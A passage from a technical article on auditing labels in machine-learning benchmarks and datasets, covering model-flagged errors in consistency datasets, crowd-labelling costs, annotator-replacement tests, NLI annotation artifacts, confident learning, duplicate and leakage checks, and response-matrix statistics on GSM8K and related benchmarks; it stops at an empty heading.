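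The experts overturned 84 of the 640 labels, or 13%. They read roughly two disputed examples for each error they found. Precision, the share of disputed labels that were wrong, ranged from 28% on PAWS to 62% on BEGIN. As on MMLU, it rose with the models' confidence. Current models would probably raise fewer false alarms than GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did.

Of the 182 disputes, the original label was wrong in 84 and the models were wrong in 98, so the models were not better annotators overall than the people who built the datasets. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have improved BEGIN but made the other three datasets worse. Having experts decide the disputes improved all four.

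Recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the 458 examples on which the models and the original label agreed. Some of those labels are probably wrong, since people easily overlook inconsistencies. When the two experts changed labels during their discussion, 69% of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had spotted a problem the other had missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries (26%) that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. That share is large, though the reviewers worked from a model's suggestions and may have accepted too many of them. In medical text, *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) likewise reports that first-pass annotators miss errors that later reviewers confirm. Adding a model's candidates helped, but the first annotators were still needed.

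A choice between two labels also hides ambiguity. Nahum's experts still disagreed on about 7% of the examples after their discussion, but they had no category for ambiguous examples. An ambiguous example therefore counted as an error or as a sound label depending on how the experts settled it, and nobody outside the study checked their decisions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar audit of fact-checking datasets in which reviewers could also call an example ambiguous, and they did so for 159 of the flagged examples.

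### Model scores after correction

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. The paper ranks nine models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one. GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, dropped from 0.84 to 0.80, which moved it from second place to eighth. It had learned from the faulty labels to call too many examples inconsistent.

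Part of this gain arises because the experts reviewed only examples where the joint label from GPT-4 and PaLM 2 differed from the original label, so corrections could only raise the pair's score. The models still get credit for any mistake they share with the original label. Their joint label matches 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. If 5% of the 458 unchecked labels were wrong, the true figure would be 81% rather than 85%. Most of the gain would remain, but a fair comparison between models also requires experts to review a random sample of the undisputed examples.

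Nahum and colleagues also tried correcting training data without experts. They removed or reversed the labels that the models contradicted with the highest confidence, which improved models trained on the data by up to 4%. A few wrong reversals do limited harm in training data, but each one would add an error to a test set.

### Why crowd labels cost more and were worse

A crowd label cost about 68 times as much as a GPT-4 label. Three workers labelled each of 400 examples, which cost $1.43 per example, while all eight model labels for an example cost about three cents. Nahum and colleagues estimate that models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than people. That is about right for the average single label, but models were only about 50 times cheaper per example because each example received eight model labels and three crowd labels.

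The $1.43 doesn't include the researchers' time. Each worker had to write a short explanation, and the researchers read every one. They approved 1,200 answers and rejected 1,163, often because the explanation was meaningless or copied from the example. Rejected tasks went back to the pool, and it took about five rounds to finish.

Even the approved labels were close to random when compared with the experts' corrected ones. All three workers agreed on only 41% of the examples. Among those that all three called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected label. A careless reader who misses one changed word will answer "consistent", and a majority vote can't correct the error if the other two workers miss it too. Workers who labelled many examples did better, but most labelled only a few.

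These workers were only lightly screened, with at least 50 approved tasks each. The paper's second study uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries, whose crowd workers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks. Five crowd workers and three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Nahum and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the summaries again, treating the crowd's median rating as the original label and the experts' median as the standard. They then looked at the ratings that differed from the crowd's by more than one point. At every level of confidence, the models' ratings were closer to the experts' more often than the crowd's were.

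The SummEval crowd workers agreed with each other almost as much as the experts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 versus 0.58, but their ratings barely correlated with the experts'. Stricter screening selected workers who were consistent but apparently judged the summaries by different standards.

Discarding bad workers' answers also raises the cost of the usable ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" was singular or plural for $40.98 per 100 examples. Keeping only some of the workers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate.

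### Prices with current models

Newer studies show that the price gap between human and model labels depends heavily on the model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label for hate speech in TikTok comments and about 0.1 cents per label for GPT-5.2. But *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 for three crowd labels, and no more than $0.0025 for a self-hosted model. Model prices in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) range even more widely, from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction.

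The price also depends on the amount of text. Nahum's models answered with a single digit, whereas the $0.36 estimate allows for about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per example. An auditor who wants a model to reason at length and explain its objections can expect a price nearer the top of these ranges. The explanation may still save money if it shortens the expert's review.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

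A low price is useful only if the labels are good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide this from a small sample. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model better matches the others. For person $j$, let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of examples on which the model matches the others at least as well as $j$ does, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which $j$ matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. The model beats person $j$ if a significance test supports

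$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j-\varepsilon.$$

The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Because experts are expensive, a model can pass against them even if it is somewhat worse than they are.

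On SummEval, all six models failed when given a plain instruction. The experts had given 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency, while most of the models gave it to only about 30%. Mistral, a small model whose ratings hardly correlated with the experts', passed on consistency because, like the experts, it gave mostly top marks.

The same thing can happen in a benchmark audit, where most items are sound. Suppose three experts each mark six of 100 items as defective. A model that calls every item sound differs from each expert on six items, so $\rho^h_j$ exceeds $\rho^f_j$ by at most 0.06. With a margin of 0.2, the model passes without finding any defects. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and an audit should use it.

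A newer test is harder to fool in this way. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ the agreement after the replacement, the model passes when the resampled results show with 95% confidence that

$$R_m > R_h-0.1(1-R_h).$$

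In the same example, if the experts' alpha were 0.50, the model that always answers "sound" would lower it to about 0.23 and fail the test, which requires more than 0.45. The test also works when different people label different items, as is usual with crowd workers.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed. Models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset pairs, or 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. With the default prompt on SummEval, it raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54. Even with current models, a team needs to test the particular model on the particular task.

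Passing either test shows only that a model agrees well enough with the people in the comparison, and neither test can detect a mistake that the model and those people share. Passing means very little if the people are unreliable. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2. Nahum's crowd workers fall below that minimum, with agreement of 0.07. A team with just one expert can use another version of Calderon's test, which checks whether the model or a cheaper human annotator matches the expert more closely.

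## Checks that use only the dataset: language inference and image test sets

Auditing MMLU and the factual-consistency datasets required people or language models to read or answer the items. Data-only checks instead look for suspicious patterns in the text and labels. SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for natural language inference, contain a well-known pattern of this kind. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true.

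Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone.

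| Test set | Always choosing the commonest label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier does well because workers took the same shortcuts. For an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose, and for a contradiction, they often used a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example premise is about two dogs running through a field, and the example hypotheses include "There are animals outdoors" and one about puppies running to catch a stick. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

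Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. To see how much the artifacts help models, they split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Mislabelled items may explain some of that gap, because they are also more likely to end up among the hard ones.

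An artifact is a fault in the dataset as a whole and doesn't make any single item wrong. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". The word "not" is a clue to the label, contradiction, but that label is correct. Precision and recall over items therefore don't apply to this check. Deleting the affected items doesn't fix the fault, because if an auditor removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that the label is entailment or neutral.

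### Finding the words that give the label away

To find the responsible words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 for each label, and "sleeping" appears in 300 of them, 240 of which are contradictions. Then $p(w,c)$ is 240/30,000 = 0.008, $p(w)$ is 300/30,000 = 0.01 and $p(c)$ is 1/3. The ratio $p(w,c)/(p(w)\,p(c))$ is 2.4, so "sleeping" appears in contradictions 2.4 times as often as it would by chance. Its PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.4, which is 0.88.

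PMI alone gives rare words too much weight. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, gets a PMI of 1.10, although three occurrences are weak evidence. The researchers therefore added 100 to every word-label count before calculating PMI, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace this adjustment with a significance test. They start from the assumption that no single word should carry information about the label. With three equally common labels, each should accompany a word a third of the time, so $p_0=1/3$. If the word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences has a particular label, the test statistic is

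$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

The table applies both measures to three invented words.

| Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 9,000 | 38% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 9.4 |

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing all of them at the usual threshold would produce many chance findings. Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, so $z$ has to exceed roughly 5. The very common word in the last row easily exceeds this threshold, although PMI would rank it low. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

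Such weak clues do affect models. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI a single word and no other text. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, when the word had a high $z$ for that label than when it had a low $z$.

The number of flagged words depends on dataset size, because more data makes the same bias easier to detect. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of commonsense statements, reports only 83 flagged words out of 3,852, but this doesn't show that it is cleaner than SNLI. The accuracy of a model that doesn't see the premise is easier to compare. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, this accuracy was about 60% on items by lay writers. Words and labels were less closely associated in items by experts.

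### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that flags mislabelled items using an ordinary classifier fitted to the dataset's own labels. Word statistics describe a dataset but don't flag these items.

1. Divide the dataset into parts. Train the classifier on all parts but one, and have it estimate the probability of each label for the items in the remaining part. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw that item's label. This is cross-validation.
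2. Calculate a threshold for each class. The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ over the items labelled $j$.
3. Go through the items again. If an item's probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$, count it as a probable $j$, whatever its label. If it reaches several thresholds, use the class with the highest probability.
4. Scale the counts so that they add up to the number of items with each label. The share of items whose probable class differs from their label is the estimated error rate. If this implies $k$ errors, flag the $k$ items where the probability of the given label falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

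Take ten pictures, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "dog".

| Label | Probability of the given label for each picture | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Dog | 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.60 |

The last "cat" has a dog probability of 0.85, above the dog threshold of 0.60, so it counts as a probable dog. The last "dog" has a cat probability of 0.90 and counts as a probable cat. The fourth "dog" has a cat probability of 0.55, slightly higher than its dog probability, but both are below their thresholds, so the method leaves it out of the count.

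That gives four probable cats and one probable dog among the "cat" labels, and three probable dogs and one probable cat among the "dog" labels. Scaling the second group from four pictures to five turns its one error into 1.25. The estimated total is 2.25 errors in ten pictures, so the method flags the two pictures with the largest gaps.

Class thresholds help because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others. The method assumes that the chance of mislabelling depends only on an item's true class, but a blurred photo of a tiger is probably more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

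### Ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which have millions of items, workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

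| Dataset | Content | Flags checked | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos, 256 classes | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |
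| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flags and the error rate was 3.3%. This error rate is a lower bound because it leaves out errors the method didn't flag.

A "confirmed" error may not be a labelling mistake. In IMDB, a majority of workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of the 725 confirmed errors, and there was no majority for the other 552. IMDB's labels come from the star rating that the reviewer gave the film, so if readers can't tell whether a review is positive, the text is ambiguous but the label is hardly a mistake.

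For ImageNet, experts also checked a sample of flagged and unflagged images, spending 67 seconds per label where the crowd workers spent five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. These rates imply about 2,250 errors among ImageNet's 5,440 flagged images and 7,130 among its 44,560 unflagged ones, which puts recall at roughly a quarter. The true error rate would be close to 20%, three times the figure in the table.

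In over half of the missed errors, the given label and another label were both correct. For images where the classifier's suggestion should have replaced the given label, the same calculation gives a recall of about 40%, but this estimate is based on only about 32 missed errors in the sample.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on just the 1,428 images where workers agreed on a replacement label, NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the dataset's systematic labelling mistakes. The selection of images may also contribute, because the suggested replacements came from a ResNet-50, which favours models that make similar predictions. A ResNet-50 came second on these images.

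The crowd work cost $1,623 for five judgements on each of 15,620 flags, or about two cents per judgement, ten cents per flag and 21 cents per confirmed error. Nahum's crowd workers cost 48 cents per label, but they had to read two texts and write an explanation. The computing was also cheap because it needed only one desktop computer with a single graphics card.

### Duplicates, overlap and format

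A copy of a test item in the training data lets a model answer from memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for copies in CIFAR by training a small network on the training images and using it to find the most similar training image for each test image. A person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. They found duplicates for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's, including copies within the test set. Replacing those test images raised the average error rate of six models by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, but left the models' ranking almost unchanged.

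The count depends on what qualifies as a duplicate. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) includes any pair that shows the same object in the same pose, and reports about 8% for CIFAR-10. The count also depends on whether people inspect the matches. For *Reversible Column Networks* (2022), an automatic search for copies of ImageNet test images in a large training set flagged more than 10,000 images, but only about 1,200 were real copies.

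Duplicates can also expose a wrong label. If two identical items have different labels and only one label can be right, at least one label is wrong, though the data don't show which. ImageNet has a related fault, as its list of classes includes "maillot" twice.

For text, the auditor can search web pages or training data for benchmark questions that have leaked. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that finds exact strings in web-scale text collections. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier tool, Infini-gram, to search six training collections for questions that people had already looked up online. The tool's results matched the human ones only 52–56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08 at best. Some of the disagreement is expected, because a question can be online without being in a particular collection, but exact search also misses questions that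 are worded slightly differently. Leakage is also a concern for SWE-bench, whose coding tasks come from public projects.

Answer positions are easier to check. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from an even spread. A model that always chose the more common of the two would score at least 40% without reading the questions. Rotating the options corrects the imbalance without changing the text of the answers.

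Other format checks detect poor question-writing, such as "none of the above" among the options. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a toolkit called SAQUET that checks 19 such rules on exam questions. For "none of the above", which a text search can find, F1 was between 0.91 and 1.00 across subjects. For questions with several correct answers, it was between 0 and 0.46, even though the check also used a language model. SAQUET's overall accuracy was 94%, one percentage point higher than a checker that never reported a flaw would score.

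### BenchMarker: twelve multiple-choice benchmarks

BenchMarker combines several of these ideas. Balepur and colleagues used it to check up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks for online copies, shortcuts and writing flaws. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Found online | Has a shortcut | Breaks at least two writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 6% | 97% |
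| MMLU | 45% | 9% | 64% |
| SAT mathematics | 24% | 21% | 25% |
| SocialIQA | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 14% | 100% |

As released, all three checks use language models, but they depend on them to different degrees.

The search for online copies has the least need for a model. BenchMarker sends the question and its correct answer to Google, and GPT-5 judges whether the results contain the question. GPT-5's judgments matched human searches on 71% of 229 questions. Flagging a question whenever Google returned any result matched them on 73%. This rule doesn't need a model, though it does rely on data outside the dataset. GPT-5's advantage is that it can explain its decision.

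The shortcut check requires models. Three of them try to answer from the options alone, much as the fastText classifier did with half of each SNLI item. But large models have far more knowledge than fastText and may work out the question. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might guess that the question is about recycling and answer it properly, or it might choose the can because it is the only drink. BenchMarker therefore asks the models to guess the question too, and reports a shortcut only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question. The models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

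BenchMarker checks for writing flaws by prompting a model separately for each of 19 rules. A short program is enough to check some rules, such as those that forbid "all of the above" or require numerical options to be in order. Others require judgement, such as the rule that wrong options should be plausible.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 for writing flaws was 0.66 on questions from AI benchmarks but only 0.39 on educational exams. This looks like a failure to generalise, but most of the drop has a simpler explanation. People found a flaw in 26% of the benchmark judgements (one rule applied to one question) and in only 7–8% of the educational ones. The published accuracy and F1 imply roughly these figures:

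| | AI benchmarks | Educational exams |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 67% | 60% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 13% | 12% |
| Precision | 65% | 29% |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Even with the same recall and false-alarm rate, F1 would have fallen to about 0.41 because flaws are rarer in the exams. The benchmark sample had an unusually high share of flawed questions because the researchers deliberately included ones that GPT-5 had flagged. On a well-written benchmark, precision would probably be closer to the lower figure.

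Removing questions that broke two or more rules moved some of the ten tested models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing random questions did. Moore and Diana point out that the remaining questions may also differ from the removed ones in content and difficulty, so the change doesn't show how repairing the flaws would affect the ranking.

A full BenchMarker run costs 10 to 15 cents per question with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about two cents with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running it on all of MMLU would cost around $1,500 with Pro or $300 with Flash. Word counts, answer-position counts and simple format rules cost almost nothing to run once somebody has written the program.

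### Why a wrong key can escape

None of BenchMarker's 19 rules tests whether the keyed answer is true. MMLU and MMLU-Redux both broke 12% of the rules on average, although experts had checked MMLU-Redux for wrong keys. Writing quality and correctness are largely separate. The MMLU question with the claim that blood lactate falls during intense exercise could be well written, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording that lactate rises.

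Confident learning is designed to find wrong labels, but it needs many examples of each class. ImageNet has 50 test images for every class, so a classifier can learn what a tiger usually looks like. In MMLU, the labels are the letters A to D, and knowing that B is right for one question doesn't help predict the answer to the next. An auditor could train a classifier to judge whether each option is correct, but it would need knowledge of physiology to catch the lactate error, and the audit would then be a model-answer check. Auditors can also use statistics on model responses to find such errors.

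Even with enough examples, the classifier learns from the labels it is supposed to check. If annotators consistently confuse two species, it learns the same confusion and has no basis for flagging the errors. It also flags correct labels on unusual items, such as a photo of an airfield taken from a cockpit and labelled "airplane".

One ImageNet photo shows why experts should check flagged labels in specialised subjects. It was labelled "tick", the classifier suggested "scorpion", and the crowd workers agreed with the classifier. The animal is a camel spider, so the method was right to flag the label but suggested a wrong replacement.

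## GSM8K and eight other benchmarks: statistics on model responses

When a benchmark's questions are too varied for confident learning, an auditor can use its response matrix, a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Truong and colleagues search this table for questions that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. They tested their method most closely on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, because another team had already checked it for faulty questions.

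### GSM8K-Platinum

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, wanted to know whether models that score about 95% on easy benchmarks still make real mistakes or lose the other 5% only to bad questions. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key if that was the only error, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

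They cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks in this way and called the results platinum benchmarks. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected the answer key for one more, a total of 9%, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. Truong and colleagues used a larger set of these annotations, GSM8K-Platinum, in which 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) are invalid.

On MMLU, people reviewed a question only if all twelve models disagreed with the key. Here one model was enough, so people had to review more questions but missed fewer faults. They still missed some, because every model may interpret an ambiguous question as its author did. The GSM8K results suggest that this is common. The 24 models had an average of 10.1 answers marked wrong on the 300 questions before the cleaning and 5.2 afterwards, so a typical model lost only about five marks on the 27 faulty questions and matched the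 key on the other 22.

The annotations seem careful. MMLU-Redux also includes 100 of the high-school mathematics questions, and the two sets of labels agree on 99 of them. On the other, Vendrow and colleagues found that an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer key with a wrong one.

Cleaning GSM8K also changed the ranking of models. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest.

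### Why sound questions correlate

A benchmark usually gives each model a single number, its total or average score. Truong and colleagues start by asking what must be true of the questions for that number to capture all the information the responses contain about a model's ability.

Take two models with the same total. The first passes question $j$ and fails question $k$, the second does the reverse, and they match on everything else. If the total is a complete summary, this difference can't be evidence that either model is better. Let $p_j(\theta)$ be the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ passes question $j$. The ratio of the likelihoods of the two response patterns is

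$$\frac{p_j(\theta)}{1-p_j(\theta)}\times\frac{1-p_k(\theta)}{p_k(\theta)},$$

and it has to be the same at every ability. If it rose with $\theta$, passing $j$ instead of $k$ would be a sign of a stronger model, and the total would have left that information out. So the odds of passing $j$ are always a fixed multiple of the odds of passing $k$. This means that all questions have the same S-shaped curve, shifted left or right by a difficulty $z_j$:

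$$p_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z_j)}}.$$

This is the Rasch model, which is widely used in educational testing. Under it, a more able AI model is more likely to pass each question. AI models that pass one question therefore tend to pass the others, so results on any two questions are positively correlated.

Real benchmarks don't fit the Rasch model exactly, but the conclusion holds under much weaker assumptions. The curves can have different shapes, as long as the probability of a correct answer rises with ability on every question and a model's results on different questions are independent once its ability is fixed. A question that correlates negatively with the rest doesn't fit these assumptions, possibly because its answer key is wrong.

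### Three statistics and a small example

Truong and colleagues use three statistics. The simplest is the item-total correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the marks on question $j$, written $X_j$, and the models' total scores $S$:

$$r_j=\frac{\text{Cov}(X_j,S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}.$$

Here is an invented response matrix with six models and six questions. The three strongest models all fail Q6.

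| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.94 | |
| Scalability coefficient | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.22 | −3.84 | |

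The average total is 3, so the totals differ from it by 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 12. The average mark on Q6 is 0.5, so A, B and C are at −0.5 and the other three at +0.5, and those squares add up to 1.5. Multiplying the two differences for each model and adding the products gives −4. The correlation is

$$r_6=\frac{-4}{\sqrt{1.5\times 12}}=-0.94.$$

Suppose a reviewer finds that the key for Q6 was wrong and that A, B and C were right. With the corrected key, the totals become 6, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 0, and the item-total correlation of Q6 rises to 0.98.

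The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions at a time. It assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed level of performance on each question and passes if that level is above a threshold. It is the correlation the two levels would need to have to produce the observed passes and failures. If $a$ models pass both questions, $b$ pass only the first, $c$ pass only the second and $d$ fail both, the correlation has the same sign as $ad-bc$. For Q1 and Q6, this is $1\times0-3\times2=-6$, so the correlation is negative. A question's score is its average tetrachoric correlation with all the other questions.

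An ordinary correlation between two questions can't reach 1 if one is easier than the other. The tetrachoric correlation doesn't have this limit, but it becomes unstable when one of the four counts is zero, as $d$ is here. Zero counts are common when there are few models or the questions are very easy.

The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the other questions and compares the sum with the amount of random variation to expect. With $M$ models, it is

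$$Z_j=\sqrt{M-1}\;\frac{\sum_{k\neq j}\text{Cov}(X_j,X_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\neq j}\text{Var}(X_j)\,\text{Var}(X_k)}}.$$

The choice between the three hardly matters on GSM8K. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) measured how often each statistic ranks a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one. All three did so 87% of the time, compared with 75% for a measure of difficulty alone. On MMLU's high-school mathematics, they did so only 77–79% of the time. A new statistic reached 91%. It measures how well the marks on one question predict those on another, assuming that a higher mark on one never predicts a lower mark on the other. However, the list of faulty questions in this comparison includes some that Truong and colleagues found using their own statistics, so the test isn't fully independent.

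### The 50 most suspicious questions in nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues used model responses from the HELM leaderboard to rank the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation. Reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | Psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
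| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | The same two |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources |
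| ThaiExam (Thai school and investment exams) | 40 | 560 | Native Thai speaker |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's authors |

The highest precision was 84%, or 42 faulty questions out of 50. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the work, presents 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but the paper gives it as the maximum.

Precision would be hard to compare between these benchmarks in any case, because 50 questions are a fifth of MMLU clinical knowledge and less than 1% of AIR-Bench. A precision of 84% would require at least 17% of the clinical knowledge questions to be faulty, but very few of AIR-Bench's.

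Many of the confirmed faults would lower a capable model's score. One GSM8K problem is to find the value of a 20,000-dollar car after three years if it loses value at a constant rate of 21% per year. The answer key subtracts 4,200 dollars each year and gives 7,400 dollars. A model that takes 21% off the remaining value each year gets 9,861 dollars and is marked wrong. An AIR-Bench prompt in heavy slang requests a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company, to test whether the model will write a negative stereotype of a South Asian woman. Models that can't interpret the slang score better because they write about actual birds.

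Other faults come from how the questions were collected. One ThaiExam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the software that read the scanned exam misread the Thai numeral seven as three, which looks similar, so no option is correct.

On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that GSM8K-Platinum had missed. Scoring the 50 questions against only the 88 known faults would have lowered the measured precision by up to 32 percentage points.

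GSM8K-Platinum's labels also leave out grading faults, which Truong and colleagues counted. HELM's grader treats the last number in a response as the answer and compares it with the answer key as text. On a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars, it accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00". Such faults are specific to HELM's version of GSM8K, and a team can avoid them by using a better grader.

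### Falling returns

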